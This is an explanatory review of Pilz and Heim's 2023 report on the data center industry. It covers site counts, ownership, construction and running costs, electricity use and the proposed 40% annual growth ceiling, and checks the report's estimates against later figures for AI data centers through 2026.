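# Compute at Scale: Pilz and Heim's 2023 Survey of the Data Center Industry

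## What the report is and how a data center works

A data center is a facility that houses computer hardware at scale. It includes the building and the power supply, cooling, network connections, backup equipment and security that keep the hardware running. Online banking, video streaming, e-mail and cloud storage depend on data centers. So do large AI models, which need thousands of specialized chips working together during training and many more machines afterwards to answer users. In *Compute at Scale* (2023), Pilz and Heim describe the industry that builds and runs these facilities. They estimate how many there are, who owns them, what they cost and how much electricity they use, and consider how fast the industry could grow if demand for AI rose very rapidly.

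### Who wrote it and why

Konstantin Pilz did the research. The report is written in the first person singular, and in the acknowledgements Pilz thanks Lennart Heim for mentoring the project, scoping its questions and giving feedback on drafts. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization in Oxford. Pilz was a research assistant there, according to *Konstantin Pilz*, a staff profile from CSET, the Georgetown University research center he joined next. Heim was a research fellow who led GovAI's work on compute governance, the use of computing power to steer AI development, according to *Lennart Heim*, his Lawfare author page. The report names no publisher, but GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* lists it among its researchers' publications. Pilz and Heim dated the report July 2023, posted it on the preprint server arXiv on November 5, 2023, and had revised it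 three times by November 22.

Pilz and Heim study data centers because they supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. They write that more powerful hardware has arguably driven recent progress in AI more than anything else, and that developers train the largest models almost exclusively in data centers. Knowing where the big data centers are and who controls them therefore gives a rough idea of who could train an advanced model. Pilz and Heim regard training as the most worrying step for safety, so rules for data centers might be a way to regulate it. They also wanted to help forecast the spread of AI services, which cannot outpace the construction of places to run them.

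Even so, most of the report is about the industry. The argument about governance is mainly in a companion assessment by Pilz. Heim recommends it alongside the report in the reading list *Transformative AI and Compute*.

### The evidence and its gaps

Pilz spent about 400 hours on the project, half of them writing, and aimed for breadth over depth. The sources were public data, conversations with industry experts (mostly unnamed) and a conference in March 2023. Pilz also credits key insights to an unfinished 200-hour study by the consultant William Hodkins, cited only as "draft report". At least one headline number, the capacity of about 20 megawatts (MW) for a typical new data center, rests on that draft, which readers cannot check. The list of units near the front of the report gives 10 MW for the same thing, and Pilz and Heim do not explain the difference.

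A more serious weakness is that the public data cover some kinds of data centers much better than others. Information is fairly systematic for colocation data centers, whose owners provide space, power and cooling for other organizations' hardware, but scarce for enterprise data centers, whose owners also own the machines inside. Pilz's impression was that large AI clusters are mostly in enterprise data centers, so the evidence is thinnest for the sites that matter most to the project's purpose. The data are also skewed towards smaller companies and towards the United States and Europe. Pilz warns that the findings probably do not fully apply to China, and says industry experts warned that market figures are often unreliable.

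Pilz and Heim began the project because of AI, but their report covers data centers of every kind, focusing on those above 10 MW. They judged it infeasible to split the industry into AI and non-AI parts because a single site may host both, and they report that sites used only for AI training were uncommon. They leave out chip manufacturing because other researchers had already studied it at length.

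The decision not to separate AI from the rest was reasonable in 2023 but is less so now, because researchers can count at least some of the AI hardware directly. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Heim and two coauthors assembled a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, which are very large clusters of linked AI chips that can train an advanced model. The dataset counts clusters rather than data centers, though, and most data centers hold no such clusters, while one may hold several.

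### From the grid to the chip

A data center usually draws high-voltage electricity from the local grid. Transformers lower the voltage to a usable level, and a large site has a substation for this. A central distribution unit then divides the supply among the computers, the cooling system, and smaller loads such as security and the control room. Some sites also generate a little of their own power, for instance from solar panels.

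If the grid fails, batteries take over. This uninterruptible power supply needs to last only a few minutes, because diesel generators start up if the outage goes on longer. Operators who want more protection duplicate equipment, up to a complete second set of power, cooling and network systems ("2N"), so that the site can keep running if the whole first set fails. The Uptime Institute, an auditing company, certifies data centers in four tiers of reliability. The lowest tier guarantees 99.671% uptime, which allows about 29 hours of interruption a year, and the highest guarantees 99.995%, which allows about 26 minutes.

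The computers in a data center are servers, each roughly a desktop machine without a screen or keyboard. Each rack holds a stack of servers, a unit that powers them, and a switch that connects them to each other and to the internet. An AI server differs from an ordinary one mainly in having more memory and more AI accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI, such as graphics processors (GPUs). The connections between AI servers also have to be unusually fast, because thousands of accelerators must exchange data as they train a single model. Links to the outside world matter less during training, but they matter a great deal once the model is answering users, who notice delays.

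Nearly all the electricity that enters a server becomes heat. One H100, the newest Nvidia accelerator when Pilz was writing, draws up to 700 watts, and a large cluster gives off megawatts of heat. Heat wears out hardware and can start fires, so most operators keep their server rooms between 18 and 27°C. In 2023 they mostly did this by blowing cold air past the racks. Denser hardware needs liquid cooling. Operators can run water pipes behind the servers, run thin tubes to the chips, or submerge the whole machine in non-conductive fluid. The experts Pilz and Heim consulted expected liquid cooling to spread within a few years.

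The data center also has to get the heat out of the building. When the weather is cold enough, outside air can absorb it. Otherwise the operator can use cooling towers, which evaporate a lot of water but need little electricity, or chillers, which work like a kitchen refrigerator and need a lot of electricity but no water. Many sites use a mixture.

The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a facility uses divided by the power its computers use. At a PUE of 1.5, a facility draws 1.5 MW for every 1 MW that reaches the computers, so a third of its electricity goes to overhead such as cooling and power conversion. A facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. Pilz and Heim put the overhead of modern data centers at 10–40% of total power, or a PUE between about 1.1 and 1.7. Small sites tend to have higher PUEs than large ones.

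### Megawatts as a measure of size

Ideally, data centers would be ranked by how much computing they can do. Operators hardly ever publish that, so Pilz and Heim rank them by capacity, the most power a site can draw, measured in megawatts. A megawatt is a rate of energy use, and they estimate that 1 MW supplies about 1,000 American households. They chose capacity over floor area because a published area may refer to the campus, the building or only the server rooms, and owners fill their rooms to very different degrees.

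To turn megawatts into chips, they take a standard Nvidia server, the DGX H100, which holds eight H100s and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts (kW). The eight chips account for 5.6 kW of that, and the rest goes to the other parts of the server. One megawatt is 1,000 kW, so:

1,000 ÷ 10.2 × 8 ≈ 784 chips per MW

A typical new data center of 20 MW could then power 15,686 chips, or about 16,000 in the summary's rounding.

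That figure is too high because it assumes all the power goes to the servers, with none left for cooling. Pilz assumes a PUE of 1.2 elsewhere, when estimating running costs. At that PUE, only 16.7 MW of the 20 MW reaches the computers, enough for about 13,100 chips, or 653 per MW of total power. Even that count is high, because storage, network switches and management machines take about 10% of an AI cluster's power, according to a footnote. Subtracting that leaves roughly 11,800 chips. Pilz calls the original number a simplified estimate, and it is accurate enough to judge whether a site could hold thousands of chips or only hundreds.

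A real cluster suggests that the corrected ratio is about right. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 AI chips and needed 300 MW of power, or about 667 chips per MW.

Megawatts are only a rough proxy for compute, mainly because each new generation of chips does more work with the same energy. Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer that Pilz uses as a reference point, fits about 13,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into about 10 MW. That is 1,300 per MW, far more than would be possible with H100s, but only because an A100 draws 400 watts at its peak instead of 700. Leonardo still does less computing per megawatt than a cluster of H100s would.

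Computing power per megawatt varies by chip manufacturer as well as by chip generation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a running log of the research group's estimates, has a November 2026 entry for Huawei's Horinger site in China, which lists 170 MW and about 112,000 Huawei Ascend chips. That is 661 chips per MW, about the same as Colossus. But by Epoch AI's estimate, the whole site has the computing power of only about 81,000 H100s, or 476 per MW. An estimate of Horinger's compute based only on its megawatts, assuming H100s at a PUE of 1.2, would be more than a third too high.

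A chip count based on a site's power capacity will be too high if some of that capacity is a reserve for when the main supply fails, because the reserve normally powers no chips. Servers also rarely run at full load. Pilz assumes 75% utilization when estimating electricity bills and adds that the real figure is usually lower. A count based on the electricity a site actually consumes will therefore be too low unless it is corrected for idle time.

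### The headline estimates

The table lists Pilz and Heim's main estimates. All are 2023 figures, given as published. Pilz thought each range labeled "70%" was 70% likely to contain the true number.

| Quantity | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Data centers worldwide, from 0.1 MW upwards | 10,000–30,000 (70%) |
| Data centers above 10 MW | 335–1,325 (70%); "about 500" in the abstract |
| Data centers above 100 MW | 110–225 (70%) |
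| Share of all data centers in the United States | about a third |
| Capacity of a typical new data center | about 20 MW |
| Construction cost of a 20 MW data center, without hardware | $100–200 million |
| Power use of the whole industry | about 45 gigawatts (45,000 MW), or 1–2% of world electricity |
| Size of the data center market | about $250 billion |
| Expected market growth | about 10% a year |
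| Upper limit on yearly growth in capacity, even with explosive demand for AI | about 40% |

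## How many large data centers there are, who owns them and where they stand

Behind Pilz and Heim's range of 110–225 data centers above 100 MW is a central estimate of about 140. They started from the site lists of four American companies. Meta reported 17 data centers in the United States, and Google reported 24. Amazon's cloud business listed 29 sites as "data center location" in a compliance certificate, and Microsoft gave 14 of its sites the label "Microsoft data center". Pilz took these labels to mark the two companies' largest sites, and judged that at least 80% of all the listed sites exceeded 100 MW. Pilz then assumed that China had half as many such sites as the American companies, and added an allowance for everyone else:

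- 17 + 24 + 29 + 14 = 84 listed sites
- 84 × 0.8 ≈ 67 above 100 MW
- 67 × 1.5 ≈ 100 with China
- 100 + 40 = 140 with Apple, Oracle, colocation companies and others

Less than half of the final number comes from company lists. Pilz gives no evidence for the Chinese third of the 100, and the last 40 sites rest on "scattered reports". The claim that 80% of sites exceed 100 MW is also weakly supported. It rests mainly on a calculation for Meta, which said it had added 6,400 MW of renewable power to the grid. Wind and solar plants produce about a third of their maximum output on average, which works out at 124 MW for each of Meta's 17 sites. Pilz calls this a lower bound, because Meta probably bought most of its electricity from existing plants. But a few very large campuses could produce this average even if far fewer than 80% of sites exceeded 100 MW.

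### The power check

As a sanity check, Pilz asked how many sites of this size the industry's electricity use could support. Pilz thought that sites above 100 MW were unlikely to account for more than half of the industry's 45,000 MW, that they averaged 200 MW of capacity, and that they ran at half their capacity:

45,000 × 0.5 ÷ (200 × 0.5) = 225

This ceiling is also the upper end of the 70% interval. However, a footnote elsewhere in the report says that about 15,000 MW of the 45,000 went to cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Miners mostly use specialized sites of their own, and Pilz's count of cloud and internet companies does not include them, so their electricity should come out of the check as well:

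30,000 × 0.5 ÷ (200 × 0.5) = 150

The corrected ceiling is still consistent with 140 sites, but not with the upper half of the interval. It also depends heavily on the other inputs, which are guesses. If the sites ran at 75% of capacity, as Pilz assumes elsewhere, the ceiling would fall to 100. If they averaged 150 MW instead of 200 and ran at half capacity, it would rise to 200. So the check makes 500 such sites very unlikely, but it doesn't show whether there were 100 or 200.

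### Smaller sites

Pilz and Heim estimate that there were about 400 more data centers of 10–100 MW, with a 70% interval of 225–1,100. They don't show a calculation, but say that the figure builds on their estimate for larger sites and that an industry expert confirmed its order of magnitude. They get a range for all data centers above 10 MW by adding the low ends of the two intervals (110 + 225 = 335) and the high ends (225 + 1,100 = 1,325), and they call this a 70% interval too.

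Adding the ends of two 70% ranges does not generally give a 70% range for the total. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, they will sometimes cancel out, with one count lower than expected and the other higher, so the combined range is too wide. If the estimates are also bell-shaped and equally wide, that range would contain the true total about 86% of the time. The figure is exactly 70% if the two errors always move together.

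The mistake has little effect here because the interval for the smaller sites is much wider and accounts for most of the combined range. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the combined range would have about a 75% chance of containing the true value. Pilz also derived one estimate from the other, so their errors are probably correlated to some extent.

The estimate of 10,000–30,000 data centers of all sizes has a more serious problem. Pilz compared it with two counts of colocation sites, 2,200 from Datacenters.com and more than 8,500 from 451 Research. He divided each count by 40%, which he took as colocation's share of all data centers, and got totals of 5,500 and 21,250. But the body of the report gives 30–50% as colocation's share of *hardware*, not of sites, and says that most enterprise data centers are about a tenth the size of a colocation data center. If colocation sites held 40%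 of all hardware and these small enterprise sites held 30%, there would be 7.5 small enterprise sites for every colocation site, and 451 Research's count would imply more than 70,000 data centers. Many of them might fall below the 0.1 MW cutoff, but the upper end of 30,000 looks much less secure than the lower end.

Later counts of large sites are higher. Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm, tracks the data centers of 21 hyperscalers, the cloud and internet companies that build and own very large sites. It counted 1,000 in 2024 (*Hyperscale Data Centers Hit the Thousand Mark*) and 1,360 by the end of 2025, with another 803 planned or under construction (*U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland*). These counts include leased sites, which tend to be much smaller than the ones hyperscalers own, so some may be below 10 MW. Still, if 21 companies had 1,000 sites in 2024,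 the estimate of "about 500" worldwide in 2023 was probably too low, although the true number may well have been within the published range.

### Four ownership models

An organization can use its machines itself or rent them out online, and it can keep them in its own building or in someone else's. Pilz and Heim combine these choices into four models:

- **Own use, own building.** Meta owns the Prometheus data center in Ohio and uses it for its own AI work, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a map that draws on Epoch AI's data.
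- **Own use, rented building.** Smaller organizations often choose this because a building of their own would cost too much, but large companies do it too. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use the AI chips on a campus of the Chinese data center company VNET, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.
- **Cloud, own building.** Amazon owns a large site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and the AI company Anthropic uses it.
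- **Cloud, rented building.** An industry expert told Pilz that Microsoft often uses colocation data centers when it expands its cloud service to new regions.

In the first and third models the site is an enterprise data center, and in the other two it is a colocation data center. "Cloud" therefore describes who uses the machines rather than who owns the building. In hybrid models, the owner uses some of the computing power and rents out the rest. The world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is now a hybrid. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, and AIAIAI.FYI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor as its users.

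### Market shares in 2023 and since

Pilz and Heim estimate that enterprise data centers held 50–70% of all hardware and colocation data centers held the rest. They call these estimates uncertain, though in their summary they simply give a 60–40 split of data centers. Most enterprise sites were small, but a handful of large cloud companies had most of the capacity.

The colocation market was fragmented. Equinix, the largest company, had 11%, and most of its competitors had less than 1% each. The cloud market was much more concentrated. Amazon had 34%, Microsoft 21% and Google 11%, about two-thirds in total, and Alibaba followed with 5%. These are shares of a market for services, so they do not measure how much of the world's chips or buildings each company owned.

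More recent figures fit the 2023 division between owned and rented buildings well. Hyperscalers now control 48% of the world's data center capacity, with nearly 60% of that share in buildings they own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026), which reports Synergy's data. Other organizations' own data centers hold another 32%. Owner-occupied buildings therefore hold about 61% of capacity (29% + 32%), in the middle of Pilz and Heim's range. The mix of owners has changed, though. Other organizations' own data centers held 56% of capacity in 2018, and Synergy expects their share to fall to 19% by 2031.

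AI hardware is more concentrated than data center capacity in general. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate counts chips by owner, so it includes hardware in rented buildings. Oracle is new to the list, and had only 2% of the cloud market in Pilz and Heim's figures.

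At the same time, ownership of AI supercomputers has shifted from governments to companies. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Heim and their coauthors found that companies owned less than 40% of the computing performance in their dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total, and it includes about half of Meta's systems but none of Apple's, so the researchers did not compare individual companies. The shift towards private ownership is probably real, however, because governments disclose their systems more readily than companies do, and better coverage would probably raise the companies' share.

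### Where they are

Pilz and Heim estimated that about a third of all data centers were in the United States. Their summary puts another 25% in Europe and 20% in China, but the body of the report gives those percentages only for revenue: $95 billion in the United States (30%), $79 billion in Europe (25%) and $64 billion in China (20%). Most of their sources ranked Britain and Germany above China by number of sites, although Pilz suspected that many Chinese sites went unreported. The report therefore does not support a specific share of sites for Europe or China.

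Within countries, colocation data centers were mostly close to big cities, where their customers are. The largest cluster in the world was around Washington, DC, including northern Virginia. Hyperscalers built farther out, and Pilz and Heim expected more large sites in remote areas. These areas have more room and often more spare power, permits are easier to get, and a company building on this scale can pay for its own power lines and cables. Pilz doubted reports that the industry was moving north to Canada and Scandinavia, and thought it was more likely expanding there as well.

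The prediction about remote sites has held up. Texas is by far the most prominent state in the pipeline of American hyperscale sites, and Synergy Research Group expects Wisconsin, Indiana, Michigan and Missouri to grow rapidly in importance. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a similar national policy in China, the Eastern Data, Western Compute program, which steers power-hungry computing to western regions with cheaper electricity. In 2023, Pilz and Heim had already mentioned four government-backed megaprojects in western China.

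The United States had 580 of the 1,360 hyperscale sites at the end of 2025, or 43%, but 55% of hyperscale capacity, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*. Its share of capacity was higher because American sites are larger on average. Its lead was greater in AI supercomputers, where it had 17 times the computing performance of the European Union, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

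Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, September 2026). Its building-by-building count, made for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives China over 24 GW and the United States 56 GW. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)*, from the industry association IDCA, gives 8.5 GW for China and 29.2 GW for the United States. IDCA reports consumption while SemiAnalysis reports capacity, which explains part of the difference, but not why China has 43% of the American total in SemiAnalysis's count and 29% in IDCA's.

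| What the share measures | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of data centers, 2023 | about 33% | no reliable figure | Pilz and Heim |
| Data center revenue, 2022 | 30% | 20% | Pilz and Heim |
| Data center capacity, end of 2026 | about 50% | about 22% | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Data center power consumption, 2026 | 43% | about 13% | IDCA |
| AI supercomputer performance, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |

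### AI data centers in 2026

Epoch AI now counts AI data centers separately, using satellite images, permits and company announcements. Its latest update, from late November 2026, covers 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, of which 15.7 GW is for the computers. A site qualifies if it runs hardware specialized for AI, even if it also does other work. Buildings up to about 10 km apart can count as one site if they share an operator or a hardware owner.

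Much of the dataset's growth comes from the researchers finding more sites, so the number of sites is a poor measure of how fast companies are building. The dataset began in November 2025 with 13 American data centers that held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Of the 96 sites it covered on November 18, 20 were still under construction. China, which had only three of the 60 or so sites in the July version (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*), is probably underrepresented.

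In early 2025, Pilz, Heim and their coauthors knew of no data center campus above 1,000 MW. Now the computers alone draw 1,246 MW at Colossus 2 and 1,037 MW at New Carlisle. The next largest are an Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses (824 MW), Meta's Prometheus (676 MW) and a Microsoft site near Atlanta (636 MW).

Specialist GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", which mainly rent out AI accelerators, have become more important as data center owners since 2023. Pilz and Heim list no neoclouds among the leading cloud companies, but *US Data Center Capacity Will 'Double' Despite 'Local' Concerns* (Haranas, 2026) names them alongside Amazon and Google as builders of new American capacity. CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, has major projects in the Midwest.

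The other is the AI developer with its own data center. In 2023 Pilz saw developers moving towards the big cloud companies, with OpenAI using Microsoft's machines and Anthropic partnering with Google. Both still rely heavily on other companies' sites, but some competitors, including SpaceXAI, do not. The Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is building a site of similar size in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there and use them for answering users rather than for training. The site may begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

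### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Its chip count and computing capacity are not public, so Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated them in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They identified the rooftop cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers can use. They excluded one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. That left four buildings with room for 286 MW of computers, three of them already running. They then inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales, assuming four months between sale and installation.

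This method produced the estimate of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000–141,000. Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1,112,000 at the time, so Horinger had about 7% as much compute, or 3% to 13% if only the uncertainty about Horinger is counted.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Its computers drew 946 MW, 5.6 times Horinger's 170 MW, and did about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. Huawei could close the gap in size by putting up more buildings, since China has plenty of electricity, but closing the gap in efficiency depends on better chips, and US export controls have held Huawei back on those.

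The 7% figure was out of date within weeks. By late November, Colossus 2 had grown to the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, which lowers Horinger's figure to about 5.5%. Horinger is probably not China's largest site either. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus where ByteDance may have its chips has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, about 8% of Colossus 2's new total.

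## What data centers cost, how much power they use and what limits their growth

Pilz and Heim estimate that supporting infrastructure, meaning everything in a data center except the computers, cost $5–15 million per MW in 2023. That rate implies $100–300 million for a typical new 20 MW site, but they give $100–200 million without explaining the difference. The price depends on the location and on how much backup equipment and security the owner wants. Construction was cheapest in Chinese and Indian cities and most expensive in places like Tokyo, Zurich and the San Francisco Bay Area. Cryptocurrency miners, who need much less backup and security, paid as little as $0.5 million per MW.

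### The price of a megawatt

In an AI data center, the computers cost far more than the building. A DGX H100 server cost about $325,000 in 2023 and draws up to 10.2 kW, so the servers for 1 MW cost:

1,000 ÷ 10.2 × $325,000 ≈ $32 million

Pilz calls this estimate imprecise. Experts disagreed about whether large customers get a discount or pay extra, and one said the network linking AI servers can cost almost as much as the hardware itself. A footnote uses a much lower cost for the network.

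The $32 million is for 1 MW of computers, while the infrastructure price is for 1 MW of total power, including cooling. At a PUE of 1.2, 1 MW of total power supports only 0.83 MW of computers, which cost about $27 million. Adding the infrastructure brings the full price to $32–42 million per MW of total power. Adding it to the $32 million instead gives $37–47 million, but that sum mixes the two measures.

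*Financing the AI Buildout*, by the Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), gives a newer estimate that is directly comparable. It puts the cost of a 200 MW AI campus at $8.2 billion, or about $41 billion per GW. The 200 MW is also total power, at a PUE of 1.2.

| Cost per MW of total power | Pilz and Heim, 2023 | Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building, cooling and power supply | $5–15 million | $13 million |
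| Computers | $27 million | $28 million |
| Total | $32–42 million | $41 million |

The computers cost almost the same per megawatt, although Van Nieuwerburgh assumes much newer chips and includes the network. A likely reason is that each generation of chips does more computing per watt, which raises the cost per megawatt, while each unit of computing gets cheaper, which lowers it. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), finds that the two trends are about equally fast, though with high uncertainty. A megawatt of AI hardware therefore costs about as much as it did in 2023 but does far more computing.

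The agreement is less exact than it looks. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft gave the same $5.6 billion cost for the computers on a 200 MW campus, but it priced AI hardware at $40 million per MW and assumed that the hardware used 70% of the capacity. In the September draft, computers use 83%, which at the March price would raise the total to about $46 million per MW.

### What it costs to run

Pilz and Heim estimate three yearly costs for 1 MW of computers:

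- **Electricity:** 1,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 75% utilization × 1.2 PUE × $0.125 per kWh ≈ $986,000
- **Water:** 2,900 liters per hour × 8,760 hours × $0.0025 per liter ≈ $64,000
- **Staff:** 1–5 jobs × $55,000 = $55,000–275,000

The estimated water bill is probably too high, because it combines the top of the range for water use with a price that industrial customers rarely pay. The upper estimate for staff, five jobs per MW, also looks doubtful. Pilz derives it from a Meta site with just over 300 jobs and probably several hundred megawatts of capacity, which is closer to one job per MW.

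Together these items cost $1.1–1.3 million a year. The summary gives a figure of "at least single-digit millions". The difference comes mostly from taxes, maintenance and hardware replacement, which Pilz and Heim mention but do not estimate. Replacement is by far the largest of these. Writing off $32 million of servers over four years, the lifetime Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, adds $8 million a year. With that included, electricity makes up about a tenth of the total.

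This is why AI companies care more about how soon they can get electricity than about its price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW data center in the United States that earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A one-year delay reduces its lifetime value by about $550 million, while doubling electricity prices reduces it by $441 million. The revenue figure is the weakest part of the model because it assumes customers initially pay $10 an hour for each chip, and nobody knows how fast that price will fall.

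### Who pays for construction

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. American data center construction as a whole would require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railroads took during their boom.

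The companies are therefore turning to outside money, a shift from cash flow to debt that the Bank for International Settlements also describes in *Financing the AI boom* (2026). Under a lease, a developer borrows to build a data center and repays the loan from the tenant's rent. In a joint venture, the technology company shares ownership with investors. Meta, for instance, sold 80% of Hyperion, a 2 GW project priced at about $30 billion. At $15 million per MW, that is roughly what the buildings and power supply would cost, excluding computers.

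Much of the debt is private credit, loans from investment funds rather than banks. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates in his March draft that debt often covers 70–80% of the cost of the buildings and power infrastructure. The owners' stake is then small, and a fall in demand for AI could wipe it out.

### How much electricity the industry uses

Pilz and Heim put the industry's average power use at about 45 GW, or 1–2% of the world's electricity. In a footnote, they divide 45 GW by world electricity use of 2,600 GW, which gives 1.7%. Their list of units gives world electricity consumption as 19,000 GW, but that is roughly the world's total energy use.

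The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A terawatt-hour is an amount of energy, so dividing by the hours in a year gives the average power:

485,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 55 GW

The 45 GW includes about 15 GW for cryptocurrency mining, so the estimate of growth depends on whether the newer figure of 55 GW also includes mining. The IEA has usually counted mining separately from data centers. If it did so here, electricity use has grown by about 85%, from 30 to 55 GW. If the new figure includes mining, growth was only about 23%. The first reading is also more plausible because it fits the IEA's reported growth for 2025. The older figures are mostly for 2021, and going from 30 to 55 GW in four years takes growth of about 17% a year, the same rate that the IEA reports for 2025.

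The IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW and about 3% of the world's electricity. Their consumption would have to grow 14% a year to reach that level. In November 2026 the agency still warned that demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

### The 40% ceiling

Pilz and Heim conclude that data center capacity is unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year, even with explosive demand for AI. At 40%, capacity would double about every two years and be more than five times as large after five years. They do not derive this number from a formula or give a probability for it. They give it at the end of a chapter on bottlenecks, which they describe as more speculative than the rest, with estimates that are "particularly subjective".

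Pilz and Heim expected chips to be the most severe bottleneck, because the semiconductor supply chain is complex and Nvidia was already struggling to meet demand. They expected electricity to be the next most severe. Ireland, Singapore, Amsterdam and Virginia had all paused some construction because their grids could not supply more power. Equipment and suitable sites also limited growth. In 2022, electrical equipment took 40–50 weeks to arrive, and only 23% of suppliers said they could reliably deliver on time. Experts told Pilz that the main difficulty was the number of different parts a data center needs rather than a shortage of any one of them.

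Pilz and Heim considered staff and water minor constraints. More than half of the respondents in an industry survey had trouble finding qualified workers, but automation might replace some staff. Water limits where companies can build data centers more than it limits how much they can build, because they can cool with electricity instead.

The 40% ceiling is an estimate of how fast companies could add data centers if they had enough chips to fill them. It is based only on power and equipment, and Pilz and Heim add that a chip shortage could keep the industry from growing that fast.

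### How AI can grow faster than the ceiling

A limit of 40% on the whole industry does not limit AI compute to 40%. Growth in AI compute is the product of three factors: growth in total capacity, growth in AI's share of it, and growth in the computing done per megawatt. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 50,000 MW | 70,000 MW | × 1.4 |
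| AI's share | 10% | 13% | × 1.3 |
| AI capacity | 5,000 MW | 9,100 MW | × 1.82 |
| Compute per MW | 100 units | 130 units | × 1.3 |
| AI compute | 500,000 units | 1,183,000 units | × 2.37 |

AI compute more than doubles, although total capacity grows by exactly 40%. AI accounts for only 4,100 of the 20,000 new megawatts. If it used all of them, its capacity would grow fivefold in a year without exceeding the ceiling on total growth. The ceiling therefore hardly limits AI while AI is a small part of the industry, but it matters more as AI's share rises. A share that starts at 10% and grows by 30% a year would reach 100%, the maximum, in about nine years.

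The largest AI projects have grown much faster than 40% a year. Epoch AI found that the power needed for the largest training runs grew 2.2-fold each year, while the compute they used grew four- to fivefold. The difference comes from more efficient chips and from longer training runs, which spread the same computing over more time.

### Growth since 2023

The industry as a whole has grown at a rate well below the ceiling. Data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total global electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Electricity use at sites focused on AI rose by 50% over the same period. The capacity of what the IEA calls "AI factories", advanced data centers designed for AI, more than tripled in 18 months, which means it more than doubled each year.

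Electricity use can lag behind capacity because operators fill new buildings gradually. But construction figures also suggest growth below 40%. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft puts US capacity at about 50 GW, with another 36 GW under construction. If companies finish all of it in two years, capacity will grow by 31% a year. The September forecast, which adds 183 GW to the existing 50 by the end of 2032, implies slower growth of about 25% a year.

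In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), a report for the research organization RAND, Pilz, Heim and Yusuf Mahmood estimated how much power AI would need if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially. It would need another 10 GW in 2025 and 68 GW in total by 2027, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. By 2030 the total would be 327 GW. These figures extrapolate demand and do not show that anyone can build that much capacity.

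Even 327 GW would fit under the ceiling of 40% annual growth. At that rate from 2023, the industry's 45 GW would reach about 474 GW in 2030, more than four times the average power use that the IEA expects for that year. The ceiling is so high that growth since 2023 provides little test of it. It is useful for ruling out the most extreme scenarios, but using 40% as the expected rate would have produced forecasts that were far too high.

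### Build times and equipment

Pilz and Heim write that a large data center typically takes less than a year to build if the developer follows best practices, which now looks too optimistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW AI data center takes 24 months to go from project approval to its first running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Even the first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, one of the fastest projects, took 13 months.

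The two estimates measure slightly different things. The newer one includes the wait for electricity, which is often longer than construction, but leaves out early planning and land permits. The whole process therefore takes longer than this estimate.

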